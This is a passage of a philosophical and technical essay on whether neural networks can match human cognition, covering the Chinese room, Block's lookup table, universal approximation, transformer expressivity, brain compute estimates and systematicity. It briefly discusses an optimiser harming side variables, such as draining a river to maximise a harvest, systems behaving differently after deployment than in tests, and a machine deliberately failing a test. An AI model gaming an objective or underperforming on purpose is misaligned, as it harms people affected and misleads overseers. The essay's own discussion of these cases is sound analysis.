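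The brain-simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is the closest to neural networks. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. According to the reply, if the machine doesn't understand the story, then neither does she. Searle responded by imagining a man who operates a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in her brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, nor do the two together, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but lack the power of real neurons to cause understanding. But he grants that the system answers as well as the woman does, which is all that someone forecasting performance needs him to grant.

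Searle made the same concession when defenders combined the three replies into a robot with a simulated brain and entirely human behaviour. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his view if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour, even though the robot's performance would be the same.

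Searle supposed that such a program existed but did not predict that anyone would write one. Someone could consistently accept everything he said about the room and also bet that no computer will ever match a competent adult, but the Chinese room doesn't support that bet.

### A table of every conversation

Many people are less confident than Searle that the room contains no understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave an example in which the lack of intelligence is much harder to dispute. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He deliberately used the word "capacity" so that the definition would correctly include people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, since they still have that capacity.

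Block's machine works from a list, which its programmers make by considering every string of sentences a person could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's remarks all make sense. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine looks for strings that begin A, B, C, and so on for an hour. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand.

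Unlike Searle, Block thought that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. He also thought his imaginary Martians were intelligent, who behave as we do but process information very differently. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as searching a table, are too crude to count as intelligence.

Such a table would be impossibly large. A 500-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Almost all of the strings are gibberish, but English carries about five bits of information per word, which still implies something like 2²⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁵³, plausible strings. Block's rough figure for an hour-long test was 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

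In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He took an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of cases the table has to cover, so a store of 10²⁰⁰ bits covers only about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits of conversation. That is roughly 670 bits, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

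Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the storage, adding storage barely changes it. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), puts the limit at 36.6 seconds for a machine as large as the universe. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger in radius, the machine would last another 0.6 seconds. A real machine would also have to fetch its answers during the conversation, and no signal travels faster than light. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, even if the machine stores one bit in every cube of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. At a more reasonable density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

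Block had expected such an objection and replied that he needed only a logical possibility. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, then even an imaginary machine could not have that capacity without being intelligent, just as even an imaginary triangle could not have four sides. Shieber accepted this reply, and it is surely right. The table proves that intelligent behaviour does not entail intelligence.

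Block's lookup table does not prove that a physically possible system could perform as well without something like reasoning. A machine that handles far more conversations than it could store has to work out most of its answers from something more compact, such as facts and procedures that apply to many cases. Block suspected that what the table lacks is a certain richness of processing, which might involve applying abstract principles to solve problems, but he admitted that he could not say much more about it.

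Block also described machines that might avoid the storage problem. One of them works out what you would type by computing the movements of every particle in your body. He thought that this machine arguably mimics your doing philosophy without doing any itself, though he left that part of his case incomplete. This example is much weaker than the table, because the simulation has to reproduce each step you would take to reach your answer, and so seems to contain something at least very like reasoning.

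Block made a more troubling suggestion. A machine that stored a modest number of conversations and used a bag of tricks for the rest might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and ramble. Shieber's calculations rule out a machine that only memorises, but not one that memorises a good deal and works out the rest, well or badly. A trained network could work this way.

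The definition could exclude the table by requiring that a system avoid a combinatorial explosion. Block replied that this gives up the purely behavioural approach, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. His objection applies to a condition on how the system searches, but much less to a limit on its total memory or running cost, which someone can measure without knowing how the system works. Turing's prediction already included a memory limit of about 10⁹ bits. By Shieber's reasoning, a table of that size would cover about 30 bits of conversation, or six words.

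### Whether the effects depend on understanding

Someone can accept everything so far and still think that real reasoning is what matters. The claim that we can set it aside when thinking about the consequences of AI needs a further premise, which is that AI's effects on work, science and safety depend on what AI systems do.

For most work and science, it is hard to deny that a system's usefulness depends on its performance, whether or not it really reasons. A correct set of accounts is just as useful to a business if the system that prepared it understood nothing about money. Mathematicians can check a proof and build on it regardless of what produced it. If the water pipes in Searle's thought experiment could translate contracts quickly and cheaply, translators would lose work to them.

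Searle thought that whether a machine has real mental states matters for safety. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, he argued that if we fear a machine with malicious motives, the motives have to be real, and that they cannot be real without consciousness. Because computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, he concluded, the prospect of their rising up and killing us by themselves "is not a real danger". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the central passage.

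In the same passage, however, Searle found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. Those robots would also have no real motives, by his account, but they would be extremely dangerous. So a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. This leaves Searle with the narrower claim that machines without minds will not cause disasters that nobody intended.

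The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whose reply to such critics MIRI also quotes, explained how they could. He was concerned with "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well the expected results satisfy the objective people have given the machine. If that objective mentions only some of the variables the machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values to improve its score even slightly. A system that sets irrigation schedules to maximise a region's harvest might drain a river, because the river's level was not part of the objective. The system need not want anything in Searle's sense to do this, so Searle's argument shows at most that the harm would not be malicious.

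"What a system does" has to include everything it would do in the situations it might meet, not only what it has done in tests. Two systems with identical test results could behave very differently once deployed, and safety depends on that difference.

The premise also fails when people care about the mind behind the behaviour for its own sake. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may want to be understood, and may feel cheated if they learn that nothing did understand them, even if every reply was what a good friend would have written.

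Moral status is a more serious exception. A performance definition leaves open whether a qualifying system is conscious, and therefore whether anyone can wrong it. Bostrom described his own definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Performance alone can't settle how people should treat a qualifying system, because if it can suffer, running a million copies of it could be terrible, even if each copy works exactly as well as a system that feels nothing.

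### What the claim means and how anyone could know it

A performance definition fixes what it means for a system to be human-level, but not how to find out whether a system meets the definition. Suppose we define a bridge as safe if it will carry any load of up to 40 tonnes for the next fifty years. This definition doesn't refer to the steel, but engineers still examine the steel to judge whether the bridge is safe, because they can't test every possible load for fifty years.

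Block criticised the crude definition of intelligence as passing a test, because it makes the test infallible. A performance definition avoids this problem if it defines intelligence by the scores an AI system would get over the whole range of tasks. Passing a particular test is then only evidence of intelligence, since a system may pass by accident or fail despite being intelligent. Block's example of such a failure was a machine that does badly because it has been programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

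Nobody can test a system on every task, so any verdict has to be based on a sample. Shieber showed how strong the evidence from a sample can be. Suppose a system counts as generally capable if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible tests, and testers pass it only if it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of the tests they run. If they draw *k* tests at random, the chance that they will pass a system that doesn't meet the standard is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). With 1,000 tests, that bound is about one in 10²⁷.

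A random sample of tasks supports conclusions only about the pool it came from, and nobody has a list of all the tasks an accountant will face in the next ten years. To conclude from the test that a system can do the job, testers have to assume that it generalises, meaning that it will do well on tasks that differ from those in the test.

Even under a performance definition, a system's inner process is evidence of how it will perform on problems it hasn't been tested on. Suppose a system multiplies three-digit numbers perfectly. It may have stored all 810,000 products, or it may carry out long multiplication, and an examiner thinks the two equally likely. On five-digit numbers, the stored table would get nothing right and the procedure would get 98% right, so the examiner should expect a score of about 49%. Further three-digit problems won't improve this forecast, because the system would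 pass them either way. Finding the procedure inside the system would raise the forecast to 98%, and finding the table would lower it to zero. A few five-digit problems would also show which method the system uses, but many of the tasks that matter most have no equally quick test.

Block gives an example of the same thing in a person. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Block used the example to show that performance can mislead us about intelligence, but it also shows that performance in one setting can mislead us about performance in another. Jones would presumably lose badly to either grandmaster alone, and anyone who knew his method could have predicted this.

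So an objection about a system's inner process, unlike one only about consciousness, can be a good reason to doubt that the system will meet the performance definition. The four-step argument doesn't rebut this objection, but researchers can test it through experiments on generalisation and studies of what networks compute.

Searle relied on a similar distinction. When some people at Yale asked him how he knew that other people understand anything, if not by their behaviour, he answered that he was asking what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. Understanding could be something other than behaviour even if behaviour were our only evidence for it. Likewise, a claim can be only about performance even when inner processes are the best evidence that it is true.

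### Whether to call it intelligence

Some critics would accept all of this but say that if "human-level intelligence" means only high scores, people should call it something else.

Searle noted that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that an automatic door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell, without meaning it literally. If AI researchers used "understand" in that sense, he thought, there would be nothing to discuss. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had claimed that computer cognition was exactly the same as human cognition. Searle wanted researchers to defend that claim or give it up, not keep the word "understand" while changing its meaning.

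He had a related complaint about the reply that AI would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires. He said this might be true, but it redefines AI as whatever artificially produces cognition, which leaves no precise thesis to test. A performance definition may be a poor account of the word "intelligence", but it avoids this problem if it specifies the tasks and thresholds, because it is then easy to see how a system could fail to meet it.

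Block considered whether he was the one redefining "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He answered that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, as our reaction to Jones shows. He also borrowed a point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about words for natural kinds. Iron pyrites can pass for gold, but a chemist who says it isn't gold hasn't redefined the word. If "intelligence" works the same way, defining it by performance makes the same mistake as defining gold as whatever looks like gold.

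A short article in *Nature* argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, objects to sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction robots. It also argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another.

These critics are probably right that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" includes something about how a system works. Block's table alone is enough to show this. But a forecaster can make the same forecast without using the word "intelligence": "By 2040, a trained neural network will do at least as well as the median skilled adult on each of these 200 tasks, at no more than this cost." Searle's and Block's arguments don't make this forecast any less likely to come true.

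Defining human-level intelligence by performance misleads people when they go back to the ordinary meaning without noticing. A company may announce human-level intelligence based on test scores, and its customers may conclude that the product understands their situation and will notice when something is wrong. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A translator may hear from a philosopher that the machine doesn't really understand Chinese and conclude that her job is safe.

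## Whether a neural network can compute what a brain computes

In his argument, Searle assumes that a program could give all the right answers. Whether a neural network could do so depends on its expressivity, the range of functions that a network of its kind could compute with some setting of its weights. For this to be possible, the right setting only has to exist, even if training doesn't find it.

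### Universal approximation

In the late 1980s, several mathematicians proved that very simple networks can approximate almost any function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single layer of neurons between the input and the output. Such a network computes

*G*(*x*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *σ*(*w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ)

where *x* is a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1. For neuron *j*, *w*ⱼ is its list of weights, *b*ⱼ is a constant added to its weighted sum, *σ* is the function it applies to the total, and *a*ⱼ is a further weight on its output. Cybenko assumed that *σ* is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it approaches 1 for large positive sums and 0 for large negative ones. He proved that for any continuous function *f* and any margin *ε* > 0, some network of this form satisfies

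|*G*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x*.

*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that one layer is still enough if *σ* is any bounded function that isn't constant, at least when the error is averaged over the inputs. Later proofs cover every continuous *σ* that is not a polynomial, including the common one that replaces negative sums with zero.

The case of a single input shows why this is plausible. If a neuron's weight is very large, its output jumps from 0 to 1 in almost a single step as the input increases. Ten of these steps, each scaled to a height of 0.1, add up to a staircase. With the steps in the right places, the staircase stays within about 0.05 of the curve *x*² from 0 to 1, and a hundred smaller steps would reduce the error to about 0.005.

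Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and a network with many inputs could need an enormous number of neurons. Dividing the range of each of n inputs into ten parts gives 10ⁿ cells. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and a network that treated each cell separately would be as impossible to build as Block's table of conversations. Functions with a helpful structure need far fewer neurons, but the theorem doesn't show that the functions involved in human cognition have such a structure.

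It also gives a weaker guarantee for sorting inputs into categories, because the correct output jumps at the boundaries between them. Cybenko proved that a network can make the misclassified share of the input space arbitrarily small, but he did not establish where the errors would fall. A network for medical diagnosis could meet this standard and still misdiagnose every case of some rare disease.

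The theorem rules out the objection that networks are the wrong kind of thing to compute what brains compute, but it doesn't show whether a network of realistic size could do it. It also assumes a fixed number of inputs, whereas a language model has to handle texts of very different lengths.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, one layer after another. If it has 80 layers and must answer immediately, its computation has only 80 successive stages, whether the prompt is 100 tokens or 100,000. It may therefore be unable to solve a problem that needs a longer sequence of steps, each depending on the one before.

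*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes this limit using a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length, as long as the number of components grows no faster than some power of the length. The components are simple, such as a gate that checks whether most of its inputs are on. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought are consistent with this. Better training would not remove the limit, because it holds even with ideal weights.

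Tracking cups as they are swapped is one problem that appears to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a series of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, and then swapping positions 2 and 5 gives B E C D A. In the opposite order, the same two swaps give E A C D B. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement.

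Five cups can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so a finite-state machine with 120 states could keep track of them by reading the swaps one at a time. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups in one pass through a series of swaps of any length, then TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Fixed-depth circuits can, however, track four cups through any number of swaps, because the possible rearrangements of four objects have a simpler mathematical structure.

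The theorem applies only to a transformer that must work for every length of series. For a series of limited length, a transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, halving the number of items each round. About a million swaps would take 20 rounds. If each round took four layers, a network with 80 layers could finish in a single pass. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large transformer that tracks the cups through any series a person would have the patience to follow, although training might not find the weights for this method.

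People don't answer in one pass either. Someone watching the cups updates their mental picture after each swap, and someone given 1,000 swaps on paper would work down the list, probably making notes.

### Writing the steps down

A language model can do the same by writing out the arrangement after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so the model has to handle only 1,200 cases, and it can use the same layers for every line. The length of the text, instead of the number of layers, then limits the number of dependent steps.

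Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in general. The answer depends on how long the chain of thought may be for an input of length *n*:

| Length of the chain | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and possibly some harder problems |
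| Up to a power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. P is the class of problems that such a machine can solve in a number of steps at most some power of *n*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives the last row of the table. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a chain of length proportional to log *n* would help, so a very short chain may add nothing.

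The proofs that longer chains add power show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, using one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. The transformer adds up the machine's previous moves to find its current position, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there. This requires checking whether two positions are exactly equal, and Merrill and Sabharwal designed a component called the layer-norm hash to do it.

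They assumed that each of the transformer's attention heads gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others, and that no token attends to itself. They also assumed that the network can rescale chosen parts of a vector, which slightly generalises the usual design, and that the precision of its numbers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the total length of the text. This last requirement is modest, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Chain of thought also helps without this growing precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues in which chain of thought lets a transformer with finite precision and a fixed number of layers solve inherently step-by-step problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

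These results have limits in practice. For a problem of 1,000 tokens, a chain of *n*³ tokens would be a billion tokens long, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable. But the results do undermine a common argument against language models, that transformers can never reason through long problems because of the limits of a single pass. This doesn't follow if the model is allowed to write down its steps.

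### The argument from the brain

None of these theorems shows that human cognition is something a Turing machine could carry out in a reasonable number of steps. The best argument for this is that brains already do the work:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Together with the senses and the rest of the body, it performs every cognitive task that people can do.
3. A finite computation can approximate the brain's contribution closely enough to do the tasks equally well.
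4. Some neural network can carry out that computation.
5. So some neural network could make the brain's contribution to every cognitive task that people can do.

No single brain can do everything, but a system could contain several networks and pass each task to a suitable one.

This argument also helps with the question Cybenko's theorem left open, which is how large a network needs to be. A brain recognises faces and follows conversations with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. These numbers are far smaller than 10⁷⁸⁴, so the functions a brain computes must have enough structure to be computed with that many neurons and synapses.

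Most of the disagreement is about step 3. The approximation doesn't have to be perfect, because brains are noisy and the same person may answer a question differently on different days. It also doesn't have to reproduce what any particular person would say, as long as it does as well on the tasks. Someone could still reject step 3 by arguing that the brain does something no computation can approximate, or that the computation would have to be impossibly large.

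### How much computation the brain's work might take

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, after consulting more than 30 experts. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. He explicitly assumed that sufficiently powerful computers can perform any cognitive task that the brain can, so his estimate can't be evidence for that assumption.

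Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods. He gave most weight to counting the signals between brain cells. If neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, then 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses pass on about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought this range would probably also cover the changes involved in learning and the processing that determines whether each neuron fires. He expected other kinds of signalling in the brain, such as slower chemical messages, to add relatively little.

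| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Programs that imitate the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10¹⁵, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ with newer models of the retina |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | A network that classifies images, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Minimum energy needed to erase information, given the brain's 20 watts | Up to about 7 × 10²¹ |
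| Communication | Traffic between the brain's parts, compared with traffic inside computers | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10%. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵. The estimate doesn't cover the computation needed to train such a system, and a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

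The individual estimates are uncertain. For example, to scale up from the image classifier, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and he called his figures for this step "very made-up". The physical limit isn't strict, because the brain's operations may not erase information in the way a computer's do. The methods also don't set a minimum, because a better design might do the same work with less computation. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the smallest number that would work.

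Estimates also depend heavily on how much biological detail matters. In a 2008 study of brain emulation that Carlsmith cites, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom give figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. It seems unlikely that thinking depends on every molecule, since a molecule can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals that cells send, and many molecular events average out. If thinking did depend on every molecule, step 3 might be true but of no practical use.

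Attempts to simulate the nematode worm *C. elegans* give good reason for caution. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. This shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to copy a nervous system, and that neuroscientists can be badly wrong about which details matter. It is weaker evidence that a neural network couldn't match the worm's abilities, because the network wouldn't have to copy the worm's neurons.

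### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in a 1994 book. Carlsmith cites both as sceptics about his starting assumption. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its proofs then correspond to a formal system *F*, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems.
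2. Kurt Gödel showed that if *F* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove. In effect, *G* states that *F* does not prove *G*.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine we choose.

The usual reply is to deny step 3. The mathematician knows that *G* is true only if she knows that *F* is consistent, and the machine can also prove that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. To do better than the machine, she would have to establish the consistency of a system that captures everything she could ever prove. Such a system might be as hard to read as the billions of weights in a trained network. People can also be mistaken about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his account of arithmetic on axioms that seemed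 sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. In 1950 Turing had already answered a version of the objection by pointing out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

The argument is also hard to apply to intelligence defined by performance. Any task that limits the length of the question and the answer is computable, because a finite table like Block's could in principle list a right answer to every question. So a proof that something is uncomputable can't show that such a task is beyond all machines. Nobody could build such a table, though, so Penrose could reply that the brain has a compact method with no compact computable equivalent. He did propose that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can simulate. If he is right, step 3 of the argument from the brain is false. But Gödel's theorem doesn't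 prove this claim about physics, and nobody has identified a cognitive task that depends on such a process.

### Whether anyone could model a mind

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith dispute the same step on different grounds. They argue that the brain is a complex system and that no mathematical model can reliably predict how such a system behaves. They also claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which would require a predictive model of it. They conclude that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual-motion machine is.

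In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) separates two meanings of "cannot" in their argument. It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method of modelling them could exist. Their conclusion needs the second, stronger claim, which they say they are making. They compare it to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, but Rapaport points out that they give no such proof. Much of their evidence concerns the failures of existing methods, and for the future they rely on the opinions of eminent physicists who doubted that mathematics would ever be able to model such systems. Even the textbook on complex systems that they cite describes these systems as "algorithmic".

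Rapaport's other reply, which is more important for neural networks, is that an AGI would not need a perfect model of the brain or of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. People act on incomplete models of the world all the time. Rapaport suggests that a system that had to take in everything would be overwhelmed.

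Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximation would not be enough, because any approximate model of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially fast. This may well be true of a model meant to predict what a particular person will say an hour from now. But a weather model that can't forecast the rain on a given day next year can still generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can hold a sensible conversation without predicting anyone's exact words. The drift would count against the possibility of human-level intelligence only if it took the machine outside the range of competent human behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it must.

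Rapaport, however, thought that statistical learning by neural networks probably would not be enough by itself, and suggested combining it with hand-built methods for common-sense reasoning. This makes little difference to whether a network could compute what a brain computes, because if those methods are computable, as he believes, an idealised transformer with an unlimited chain of thought could carry them out too. His doubts are about whether training would ever produce such a network.

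### Whether thinking needs a body

Other critics hold that cognition depends on having a body. Hubert Dreyfus, another of the sceptics Carlsmith cites, argued in the 1970s that human intelligence relies on bodily skills that nobody can write down as rules. One version of the claim is that a child might never learn what "heavy" or "behind" means without lifting things and walking around them. This may be a good reason to doubt that training on text is enough, but it doesn't rule out that some setting of the weights would work, because a network with the same weights would behave the same way however it came to have them.

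A stronger version of the objection is that the body is part of the thinking process. The state of someone's stomach and heart may affect how they judge a risk, and a potter may work out the shape of a bowl partly with her hands. A network that replaced only the brain would then lack some of what the person uses. Carlsmith estimated only the brain's share of the computation, so his figures could be too low for a system without a body. But bodies are also finite physical systems. Anyone who accepts the argument from the brain can add the body's contribution to the computation, or connect the network to sensors and limbs. The objection implies that the required system is larger, but gives no reason to think it impossible. Many of the tasks in a performance definition, such as reviewing a contract, also depend little on the body.

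### A network that prints the lottery numbers

The case that a neural network can compute what a brain computes is strong but not a proof, because it assumes that a computation of manageable size can approximate what the brain does. Anyone who rejects that assumption would need to explain what the brain does that such a computation can't approximate, and on which tasks the difference would show.

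The right weights for a task can also exist without there being any practical way to find them. For example, some setting of an existing large language model's weights would make it print next week's winning lottery numbers when asked, but there is nothing to train it on that would pick out that setting from all the others. Training is much more likely to produce human-level cognition, because there are many examples of it to learn from and developers can score a network's attempts. Theorems about expressivity can't settle whether those examples and scores are enough for training to find the right weights.

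## Whether ordinary training can find such a network

Training has to find suitable weights from a limited stock of examples and scores. One long-standing reason to doubt that it can do so for human cognition concerns an ability people rarely notice. Every English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn asked of networks

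In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and used it to argue that the mind is not a neural network. They contrasted a speaker with someone who memorises a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a kind of gap that real speakers don't have. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thoughts, even in most animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can generally learn to choose the reverse.

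Their explanation was that sentences and thoughts have reusable parts. Anyone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and that "loves" takes a noun phrase on each side, can construct both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". In the networks of the 1980s as they described them, a single node might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, and a network could have that node without one for the reverse. Such a network might also infer *P* from "*P* and *Q* and *R*" but not from "*P* and *Q*".

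Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone could build systematic networks, which always have both nodes or neither, and that a network could even run a conventional symbol-processing program. They objected that nothing in the design guarantees systematicity. If all minds are systematic, a theory of the mind has to explain why, and the only mechanism they knew of was the symbol processing that their opponents rejected. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many of those opponents had tried to build structured representations into networks.

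A forecaster doesn't need a guarantee that a network will be systematic, even if a theory of the mind does. Training may reliably produce systematic networks if the data and scores favour them, even when the design also permits unsystematic ones. Training could then be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing, and experiments can test whether it is.

### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test. They wrote a small language called SCAN, in which each command corresponds to a sequence of actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times over. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a command one word at a time, which was then the leading design for machine translation. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants on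 part of the language and tested them on the rest, dividing the commands in several ways:

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all combinations of other verbs | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all combinations of other verbs | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

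The networks needed few examples when the commands were divided at random, and one variant scored about 93% after seeing only 4% of them. But they almost completely failed to use "jump" in new combinations, although a person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean understands "jump twice" at once. They did much better with "turn left", probably because they had seen left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left".

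Adding combinations with "jump" to the training set helped. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32, 88.4%. The networks could learn to combine the word, but they needed dozens of examples where a person needs none. Even a network that scored about 90% on "turn left" handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", so it had probably not learned the rule that a person would use.

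Lake and Baroni suspected that this weakness helps explain why networks need so much training data. In a small translation experiment, they showed a network "I am daxy" with its French translation a thousand times. When they tested it on eight similar sentences, such as "you are not daxy", it translated only one correctly.

Researchers soon disagreed about what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that it does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the group that created SCAN, tested new arrangements of familiar words and found considerably more generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally, by working out the meaning of a whole from its parts. Convolutional networks, a different kind common in image recognition,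 did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors.

### Training on many small languages

Five years later, two of the same researchers got a very different result by changing the training. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer with no added machinery for handling symbols. They trained it on a stream of short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, rather than on one language. In each episode, the network saw a few instructions with the correct outputs, then had to respond to a new instruction. A word's meaning in one episode did not carry over to the next, so the network could not reduce its error by memorising meanings. It had to learn to work out what words meant from a few examples and combine those meanings. This approach is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

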